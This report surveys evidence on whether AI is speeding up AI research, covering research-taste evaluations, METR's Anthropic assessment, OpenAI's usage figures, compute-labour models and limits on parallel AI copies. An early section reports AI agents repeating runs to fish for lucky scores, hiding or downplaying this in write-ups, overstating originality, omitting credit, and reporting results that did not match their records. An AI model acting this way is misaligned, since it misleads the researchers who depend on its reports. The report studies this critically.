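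Ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems gives the model only a pass/fail result or a score for each attempt, which makes it hard to work out which part of a long attempt went wrong. More informative text, such as an error message, is often available. SDPO, introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), uses the model as its own teacher to turn that text into detailed guidance about the attempt.

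GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times the allowance in TasteVal, and no internet access. They had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower. It achieved 15% when compared over similar training times and without the improvements that Owen and Bye ruled out. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

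The agents' write-ups were misleading. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up. Sol left its repeats out entirely. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were.

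The best human experts in TasteVal repeated runs to find out which improvements were real, but the agents here did so to make lucky results look like improvements. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the agents' research carefully, which would greatly reduce the benefit of having a million automated researchers.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 did not match the paper either, even when the researchers gave it the text. Coming up with the idea was therefore only part of the difficulty.

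InnovationEval has so far used only one invention, which was successful. Many human projects find nothing, and the SDPO paper does not report how many other teams spent 3,000 hours of chip time on ideas that failed. So an agent that finds 15% of the gain might still compare well with a typical human attempt.

### When extra chips do not help

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhengxin Zhang, Ning Wang and their colleagues at Cornell University gave three AI agents even more freedom. Each agent chose a question within a given area of computer science, ran experiments and wrote a paper. Each made three attempts in each of 13 areas, producing 117 papers in total at a cost of about $9 each.

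An automatic reviewer that saw only the finished papers gave papers by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an average score of 5.45 out of 10. The same reviewer gave human papers submitted to a leading conference an average of 5.34 if they had been rejected and 5.59 if they had been accepted. Scores for all three agents fell when other AI reviewers could also inspect the code and records. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

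The main weakness was the experiments. Half of the papers relied on too little evidence, such as one small dataset or a single training run where the comparison needed several. In about a quarter, the agent had not carried out its own plan. Some also reported results or settings that did not match the records, including 5% of papers by OpenAI's Codex, 31% of those by Claude Code and 77% of those by Moonshot AI's Kimi Code.

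To test whether a shortage of compute was to blame, Zhang and colleagues reran Codex on the eight areas that need graphics chips, this time with much faster H100s. Codex's average score from the reviewers who could see the code fell from 4.51 to 4.26. They conclude that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments, not by compute.

The comparison is small, with 24 papers on each kind of chip, and covers only one agent. The paper also describes the hardware inconsistently, as one H100 in one passage and eight in another. But the result makes sense, because Codex often described its papers as pilot studies and planned fewer than six experiments for each. Faster chips would mostly have let it finish the same narrow study sooner.

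This is consistent with the shortage of compute at AI companies. Extra chips are worth little to a researcher who would use them badly, and become more valuable as the researcher's judgement improves. Gemini's researchers could be short of chips for their good experiments even though Codex had too few good experiments to use the chips it already had. If a company replaced Codex's judgement with that of a top researcher, compute might immediately become its bottleneck.

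### The same models in different tests

Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts in one test, while agents in the other two failed to produce good research. This is partly because the agents that failed used older or weaker models. TasteVal covers most of the models used in the other tests, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Efficiency in TasteVal (best expert = 1) | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
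| Kimi K2.5 | 0.09 | 77% of its papers did not match their records |
| GPT-5.4 (in Codex) | 0.21 | 41% of its papers had too little evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (in Claude Code) | 0.40 | 26% of its papers had too little evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 | 15% of SDPO's gain |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 | Fell short of SDPO despite apparently remembering it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7 | Tried to implement SDPO and gave up |

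All three agents that wrote papers used models that scored well below the expert standard in TasteVal, so their poor experiments are unsurprising. Newer models might do much better. But the models' age cannot explain all the poor results, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored above the human standard in TasteVal and still could not reproduce the gain from a method they probably knew.

The other difference is what the tests reward. A TasteVal task supplies the problem and a reliable score, and a separate agent writes the code. A researcher can do well by combining known techniques and quickly noticing which combinations work. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI solutions by originality. It found no component absent from the existing literature, either in those solutions or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts.

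The human experts' solutions contained no such component either. About 72% combined known techniques, another 20% followed an existing recipe, and the rest changed a known technique. TasteVal therefore gives little reason to think AI is worse than people at inventing methods. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something and make it work, or known techniques may be enough to get a good score.

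Choosing experiments well would be valuable even if AI could not invent anything. Much of the work of improving a large model is testing known ideas and combining the ones that help. Automated researchers with good judgement could do this with much less compute. But the gains would shrink as they used up the known ideas, and further progress would depend on someone finding new ones.

### Choosing the problem

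None of this measures whether an automated researcher can tell which problems are worth working on. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, another LessWrong essay, compares choosing a problem to picking a mountain to climb, as opposed to choosing a route up it. TasteVal tests only the choice of approach to a given problem.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, come closer to measuring judgement about what to research. They asked a panel of experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then tested whether AI models preferred the same proposals. On 92 pairs, they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the panel 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

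Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure of judgement, because nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which were best. Experts also disagree with each other on nearly a quarter of the pairs, even though the test includes only pairs on which the original judges felt strongly. If a model had better judgement than the panel, the test would count some of its best choices as mistakes.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tested whether automated researchers, given comparable background, would make the same decisions as the people who wrote 152 highly rated conference papers. In 456 attempts, the automated researchers often missed the key decisions. But a different decision could still lead to a good paper, or even a better one, and finding out would require running the experiments.

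## What the records of AI companies show so far

Tests such as TasteVal measure how well an AI system handles a prepared research problem. To find out whether AI speeds up research as a whole, researchers have to study companies that already use it every day, and those companies keep most of the relevant records secret. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let an outside group examine many of its records, and OpenAI published some of its own figures.

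### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI was accelerating the company's research. For the assessment, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to a summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered some models that Anthropic had not released, but the team did not ask to try them.

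Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have gained points on this version 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest of these was about 1.7.

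The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR judged overall that progress had roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

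All these figures measure scores on well-specified tasks. METR is unsure how closely they track usefulness in messier work. The best models also get so many of the questions right that the tests can register little further improvement.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic later disclosed that most of the models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. This fits METR's conclusion, although a few of the models could have taken far more. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. So the acceleration, if it is real, comes from people working with AI and not from automated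 researchers working alone.

Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. They also included METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

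Anthropic's estimate was similar. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both estimates rely on data from the same company.

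Large-scale reasoning training may be a simpler explanation for the change of pace. After METR's assessment came out, nostalgebraist (2024) argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, that OpenAI had gone through a similar change earlier. OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's scores changed pace in a similar way in late 2025, so the company may have benefited from this training a year later than OpenAI.

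METR partly agrees. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it attributes only the current pace mainly to AI. A new training method might raise the pace once and leave it there, while help from ever better AI should keep raising it. But one year of noisy scores is too short to show which is happening.

### Who gets credit for the extra experiments

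METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments use compute too. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. If Anthropic did this, the additional chips caused part of the acceleration that METR credited to AI.

Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

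L^0.55 × E^0.45,

where L is research labour, including the help of AI, and E is experiment compute. This is the Cobb–Douglas function, with σ equal to 1. Suppose AI makes labour four times as effective. With experiment compute on its old path, progress becomes 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times as fast. If the company also uses four times as much experiment compute, progress speeds up by a further 4^0.45, or about 1.9 times, and the two gains multiply to exactly 4. Whatever the size of the increase, as long as both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms) and compute for 45%.

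METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Splitting that 80% in the same proportions gives

0.55 × 80% = 44% for AI, and 0.45 × 80% = 36% for experiment compute,

and leaves 20% for everything else. Applied to METR's estimate of 1.9, the additional 0.9 would consist of about 0.4 from AI, 0.3 from experiment compute and 0.2 from other causes. AI on its own would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

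A company would increase compute in step with labour if it could buy every additional unit of compute at the same price, because the best ratio of compute to effective labour would then stay the same. But chips are scarce, and each further chip probably costs the company more than the last. It has to outbid others for them or take them from training and from paying customers.

Tadepalli accepts this objection and tries to measure it. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. The formula gives the same result. At that cost, the best response to a fourfold increase in effective labour is to use only 1.5 times as much experiment compute, and labour then accounts for about 80% of the joint gain. That would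 be 64% of the whole acceleration if other causes still account for a fifth of it. If Anthropic could get no more chips for experiments, METR's original figure of 80% would still hold.

The exponents are uncertain as well. If the exponent for labour were 0.9, AI would get nearly all the credit. Tadepalli replies that companies should spend on each input roughly in proportion to its exponent, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest they spend less on research staff than on research compute. This would put the exponent for labour below 0.5 and AI's share of the credit below 44%.

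Part of the disagreement is about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips only because AI had made the researchers so productive, then neither increase would have happened without AI, and one could reasonably credit AI with both. METR's 80% may be right in that sense. But a software intelligence explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips, so only the gain from labour would remain. A fourfold increase in effective labour would then make progress 2.1 times as fast instead of four times.

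METR's remarks about the coming year also leave open whether compute would limit AI research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Barlark adds that this included experiment compute, the limit that machine-learning researchers complain about most. Tadepalli's explanation is that Anthropic can keep adding chips. Compute would still limit a company that could not buy more, and Anthropic removed the analysis that might have shown whether METR's finding depended on buying more. One employee whom Barlark quotes was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that AI had removed the shortage of code but not the shortage of chips.

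The split also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but Tadepalli's figures make that much less clear.

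### How much faster the researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as fast. Cotra calculates how much faster in two steps.

Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to provide half of the progress, and the pace of progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

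The second step is to estimate how much labour this faster algorithmic progress would take. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute stays on its previous trend, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. A two- to threefold acceleration then takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. A factor of ten here means that it is as if every researcher had ten working days for each calendar day, which is more valuable than turning each researcher into a team of ten. Greenblatt defined this as "serial labor acceleration" in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and thought even a factor of four was very unlikely for Anthropic's earlier model Mythos.

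If experiment compute rose in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, Cotra's result would change, and labour would have to become only 2 to 3 times as effective. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 reduces the requirement further. If compute and algorithms contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast. That would take about 3.2 times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, and 1.8 times the labour if it rises too. The public evidence is therefore compatible with researchers who are less than twice as fast and with researchers who are ten times as fast.

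Cotra notes that Anthropic employees, asked informally, say internal models speed them up about 12-fold. Such reports deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly framed, and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

In the earlier calculation, the Gemini researcher's guess and a ρ of −0.4 implied that no amount of additional labour could make research more than 1.8 times as fast. If experiment compute stayed on its old path, algorithms improving 2 to 3 times as fast, as METR found, would exceed that ceiling. But 40% more experiment compute would raise the ceiling to 2.5, so the finding cannot rule out even this pessimistic case until somebody knows how many chips Anthropic's experiments used.

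### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its figures in two instalments. In the first, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on 18 November 2026.

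| What OpenAI measured | Result | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Running time of agents, in eight-hour days | 3.1 for every human workday by mid-August; less than 1 before June | Retries, dead ends and long waits |
| Experiments per researcher who runs any | Highest since records began in January 2025 | More chips, or smaller experiments |
| Tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided | 46% in October; 23% in March | Researchers learning which tasks to delegate |
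| Agent use by the median researcher, at list prices | Over $600 a day in mid-August; $2,400 in the November account | Longer or less careful use |

The ratio of 3.1 is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it measures how long agents run, not how much useful work they do. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who works for eight hours while four agents run for a combined total of about 25 hours. The ratio would be the same whether the agents produced five useful experiments in that time or spent most of it retrying things that failed.

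Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research, but OpenAI warned that its available compute had grown significantly over the same period. More chips would let researchers run more experiments even without help from agents. Tadepalli found the same problem in METR's assessment, which concerned a different company. A ten-minute test on one chip also counts the same as a week-long run on thousands.

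The success rates depend on which tasks people delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, but overstates it if researchers mainly learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

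Agents needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed in the six months before the September account. Popular AI notes high-level planning made up only a small part of what agents produced. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much a 46% success rate would speed up research. If a researcher's whole job consisted of two-to-four-hour tasks, and delegating them and checking the results took no time, agents that finished 46% of the work would leave the researcher with 54% and make the job 1.85 times as fast. Real delegation takes time, which would lower the figure. But agents can partly complete the tasks they fail, and researchers can have them try things that nobody would otherwise have attempted. The estimate is still far below the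 tenfold speed-up that Cotra infers at Anthropic. The companies may differ, or Anthropic's experiments may have had more chips than Cotra assumes.

Spending on agents measures how much OpenAI's researchers want to use them. A junior researcher who earns $350,000 a year costs about $1,400 per working day, and the median researcher now uses more than that in AI at list prices. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users use up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay list prices, but it could have used the same chips to serve paying customers or run experiments. It would be unlikely to keep using them for agents if it thought the agents were useless, so this spending is some evidence that they are valuable. However, companies can also overinvest in a fashionable technology, especially one they sell.

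OpenAI wrote in September that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while human labour, training compute and all other outside inputs stay fixed. Progress can be faster than it used to be without being self-sustaining in this sense. Anthropic and OpenAI are still adding chips and staff, so their records cannot directly show whether their progress would keep accelerating if those inputs stayed fixed.

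The calibration that gave a threshold of 15% and a current value of about 9% is an attempt to answer the question anyway. In the underlying model, the acceleration sustains itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

A is the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ is the speed at which it improves and C is the capability of the models. Each ε (epsilon) is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term is the φ of Whitfill and Wu's model, the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product is the feedback through AI, from algorithms to capability and from capability back to research. If the first term were 0.4, for example, the product would have to exceed 0.6.

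To meet the model's feedback requirement, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make research 15% more productive. The current estimate is 9%, about three fifths of the requirement. Ten additional points would make research 2.4 times as productive at 9% per point, and four times as productive at 15%.

The 9% is a rough average since the launch of coding agents, and the engineers' reports behind it have the same weakness as the staff surveys at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues published their calibration in September, before METR's assessment. A doubled pace of progress does not contradict it, because feedback at three fifths of the required strength can still speed up research considerably, though it cannot keep the acceleration going without more people or chips. A value above 15% for a few months would not guarantee an explosion either, since a shortage of compute,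 data or human labour could weaken the feedback later.

### Separating busier researchers from faster progress

Most of what OpenAI has published describes activity rather than progress. An experiment contributes to progress only if it is valid, its result holds up under further testing and someone changes the model or the next experiment because of it. Popular AI suggests counting how much work passes each of these stages. If researchers run three times as many experiments but the share that contributes to progress falls to a third of what it was, the company progresses no faster.

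METR's index avoids this problem by measuring the models themselves, but it doesn't separate the possible causes of their improvement. Separating AI's contribution from that of compute requires a company's records on both from before and after the pace changed. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiment compute and inference for research, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

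A monthly history of experiment compute at Anthropic is the record most directly relevant to Tadepalli's argument. In the earlier case, where AI has made labour four times as effective, AI would account for the full 80% of the acceleration if experiment compute had stayed on its old trend. Its share would be about 57% if compute had reached twice the level expected from that trend, and 44% if it had reached four times that level.

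Such a history would settle the dispute only for someone who accepts the exponents 0.55 and 0.45. The division of research spending would provide one check on them, but giving teams randomly chosen amounts of AI help or compute would be a better test. The fourfold gain in labour also needs stronger evidence than a survey. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend trials that compare people and AI on the same research tasks, and records of how researchers spend their time.

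Companies could produce much of this fairly easily. Chan and colleagues say that staff numbers, the distribution of compute and capital's share of research spending are relatively straightforward to track. Secrecy is the harder problem, because a rival could learn from Anthropic's figures which kinds of research are productive. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect the figures on compute and spending in confidence, and perhaps publish only industry totals. Those totals would not explain one company's acceleration, but officials with each company's figures could use them to test Tadepalli's explanation.

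## Whether many AI copies can work as useful colleagues

A factory owner who doubles the machines, workers and materials can at least double output by doing everything twice. Doubling the inputs to research doesn't guarantee twice as many new ideas, because two teams may find the same one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) uses this contrast to question the usual models of automated research, in which each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. In those models, enough AI copies could make progress arbitrarily fast.

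### A ceiling on useful work

Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore adds another input, parallelisation technology, which is whatever helps people or AI systems to divide research, coordinate it and put the results together. The scarcer input sets the amount of useful research:

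useful research = min(raw research inputs, what parallelisation technology can absorb).

If a company knows how to keep at most 10,000 researchers usefully busy, a million AI copies would achieve no more than 10,000 would. If better methods doubled that limit every year, the company would need almost seven years before it could use the whole million.

Part of the ceiling comes from steps that have to wait for earlier ones, as in Amdahl's law. Training a model is a long chain of calculations, each starting from the result of the last. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only if the chips or the methods get faster. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are to compute, to argue that some problems cannot be efficiently split into parts that run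 in parallel. Its examples include mathematical reasoning and physical simulation.

The rest of the ceiling depends on how well copies coordinate. They have to choose different work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell's example of technology that raises the ceiling is Anthropic's agent teams, which let many AI agents work on one project.

In Trammell's model, what happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

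* If it rises at least as fast as research inputs, it never gets in the way, and the usual models hold.
* If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but less quickly.
* If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

This weakens arguments that use r, the returns to research, to predict an explosion. Trammell's model, like older models, rules out an explosion when r is below 1. But when r is above 1, an explosion also requires the ceiling to rise quickly enough, and hardly anyone has studied how quickly it rises.

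### How often copies repeat each other

Imagine that there are 1,000 equally likely ideas, and that each researcher finds one at random without knowing what the others have found. A thousand researchers would find about 632 different ideas:

1,000 × [1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000] ≈ 632.

Ten thousand researchers would find nearly all 1,000 ideas, but that is only 1.6 times as many as 1,000 researchers would find. Duplication is much rarer in a small group. A hundred researchers would find about 95 ideas, and 1,000 would find 6.6 times as many.

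Growth models represent duplication with the exponent λ. Multiplying research effort by N multiplies the pace of progress by N^λ, so a million times the effort makes progress a million times faster if λ is 1, about 63,000 times faster if it is 0.8, and 1,000 times faster if it is 0.5. In these models, λ is the same at every scale, but in the example with 1,000 ideas it falls from about 0.82 between 100 and 1,000 researchers to 0.20 between 1,000 and 10,000. Someone who measured λ while a company was small would greatly overestimate what a huge number of copies could add.

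If the 1,000 researchers shared a list of the ideas each had taken, together they would find all 1,000 ideas instead of 632. The list would barely help 10,000 researchers, who would find nearly all the ideas without it. Real research is less limited than this because discoveries raise new questions, but those questions appear only after somebody has made the discoveries.

Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that trying more approaches to a problem at once is worthwhile when the benefits are large and each approach is unlikely to work. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If each has a 90% chance, a second independent attempt only raises the total to 99%. But if ten AI copies with a 10% chance each would all fail for the same reason, their attempts are not independent and their combined chance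 is still 10%.

### Improvements out of reach

Copies can also run out of useful work because the remaining improvements are too hard for any of them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H).

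Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. (Cunningham and Shetty write λ for the robot's reach, but it is unrelated to the duplication exponent.) Suppose h is 0.6, all the money is spent on agents, and with each million dollars they pick half of the apples still within reach. They pick 30% of all the apples with the first million, 15% with the second and 7.5% with the third, and can't pick more than 60% however much is spent.

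As of March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that an agent could improve a leading algorithm by about as much as a week of skilled human work, though elsewhere they say a month. Running the agent twice would not give two weeks' worth. They cite a test by the machine-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, who let an agent work for about two days on code that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together improved training time by 11%. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two AI contributions saved about 1% each. Muon, a training method that people invented, had saved 21%.

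The model predicts a burst of progress whenever a better AI system comes out, then a slowdown until people or the next system can make harder discoveries. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) offers some support. In August 2026, it found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency, including chess programs and data compression, but discoveries of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Hunting for flaws may suit AI copies unusually well because they can search different pieces of code and easily confirm what they find. But METR also suggests that the rise may just reflect more spending on finding flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping better algorithms secret.

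METR reports that in 2026 AI helped to solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions in mathematics. One was the Jacobian conjecture, which the mathematician Stephen Smale included in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. METR considers three solutions only weak evidence that mathematics as a whole is speeding up. But they suggest that the apple-picking model may be right about the effect of adding copies of one system and still be of little use for predicting how hard a problem the next system can solve.

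### How alike the copies are

In the example with 1,000 ideas, each researcher was equally likely to think of any idea. Suppose instead that 100 obvious ideas attract 90% of the attempts. A thousand researchers would find only about 195 different ideas, and finding 632 would take about 8,000 researchers. How much copies can achieve together therefore depends on how strongly they favour the same ideas.

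In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1, and answers to unrelated requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82, so mixing models from several companies might add less variety than one would hope.

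These scores exaggerate how much the ideas overlap. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These answers still had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they shared a topic and a style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

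The similarity between models' answers is also visible without similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, because the river is among the oldest metaphors for time and neither team collected a reliable set of human answers. Asking the models for something unexpected made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas.

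Metaphors are a long way from research, where a copy can run an experiment and change its mind. Still, even moderate likeness can use up most of the benefit of numbers. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of c, averaging the estimates of n copies is as good as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent estimates. With c at 0.5, 16 copies are worth 1.9 independent researchers, and a million copies are worth 2.

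*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern when small language models voted on or debated the answers to test questions. Two agents that differed could match or beat 16 identical ones. Even assigning agents different roles helped a little. On school mathematics problems, eight agents voted for the right answer 90.5% of the time when they had the same role and 93.7% when they had different roles. Sixteen agents with the same role did no better than eight. However, these questions had known answers, and voting cannot produce an idea that none of the voters had.

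### What happens when a company adds agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team of agents does better than a single agent with the same total computing budget. The study covered 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. In some teams the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or did both.

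| Task | Success of a single agent | Best team, compared with it | Worst team, compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Using a computer's command line | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news about a merger while another goes through official filings and a third studies the effect on operations. In the crafting game, however, an agent has to look up a recipe, then move the materials, then make the object. Teams split these steps among different agents and used up their budget on messages. A single agent averaged about 7 turns per task, while teams with both a coordinator and direct discussion averaged 44.

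Teams whose members checked each other's work made 23% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while teams whose members worked separately made slightly more. But once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks in a set, adding more agents usually made results worse.

Kim and colleagues fixed the computing budget, so a team could not win just by using more computation. That is a fair test for a company with a fixed stock of chips, but it understates what a company could gain by buying more chips to run more agents. They also used models from 2025 and earlier, and their largest team had nine agents, so the results don't show how a thousand or a million agents would perform.

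Software projects show a similar pattern in costs. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) is named after a well-known book which argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. When teams of agents built web applications, the tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose as coordination used more of them. This only measures cost, and a company in a hurry might still pay for a larger team.

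Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on research itself in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*. They gave agents four problems on which a program could score every attempt, such as making code run faster or improving the training of a small language model. With the same total spending, four agents working separately did better than one on three of the problems, by 10 to 21% on average, but no better on the language model.

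Every arrangement eventually stalled, including a team whose members could see each other's solutions. The agents kept a record of everything they had tried, and they made smaller changes as it grew. In one programming contest, the team's typical edit shrank from about 150 lines of code to 30. Tan and colleagues then erased the agents' memories and kept only the best solution so far. Over the next 30 attempts per agent, teams with fresh memories improved by 9.2%, while teams that carried on as before improved by 1.4%. The gap is uncertain because each figure comes from only three runs and the gains varied widely.

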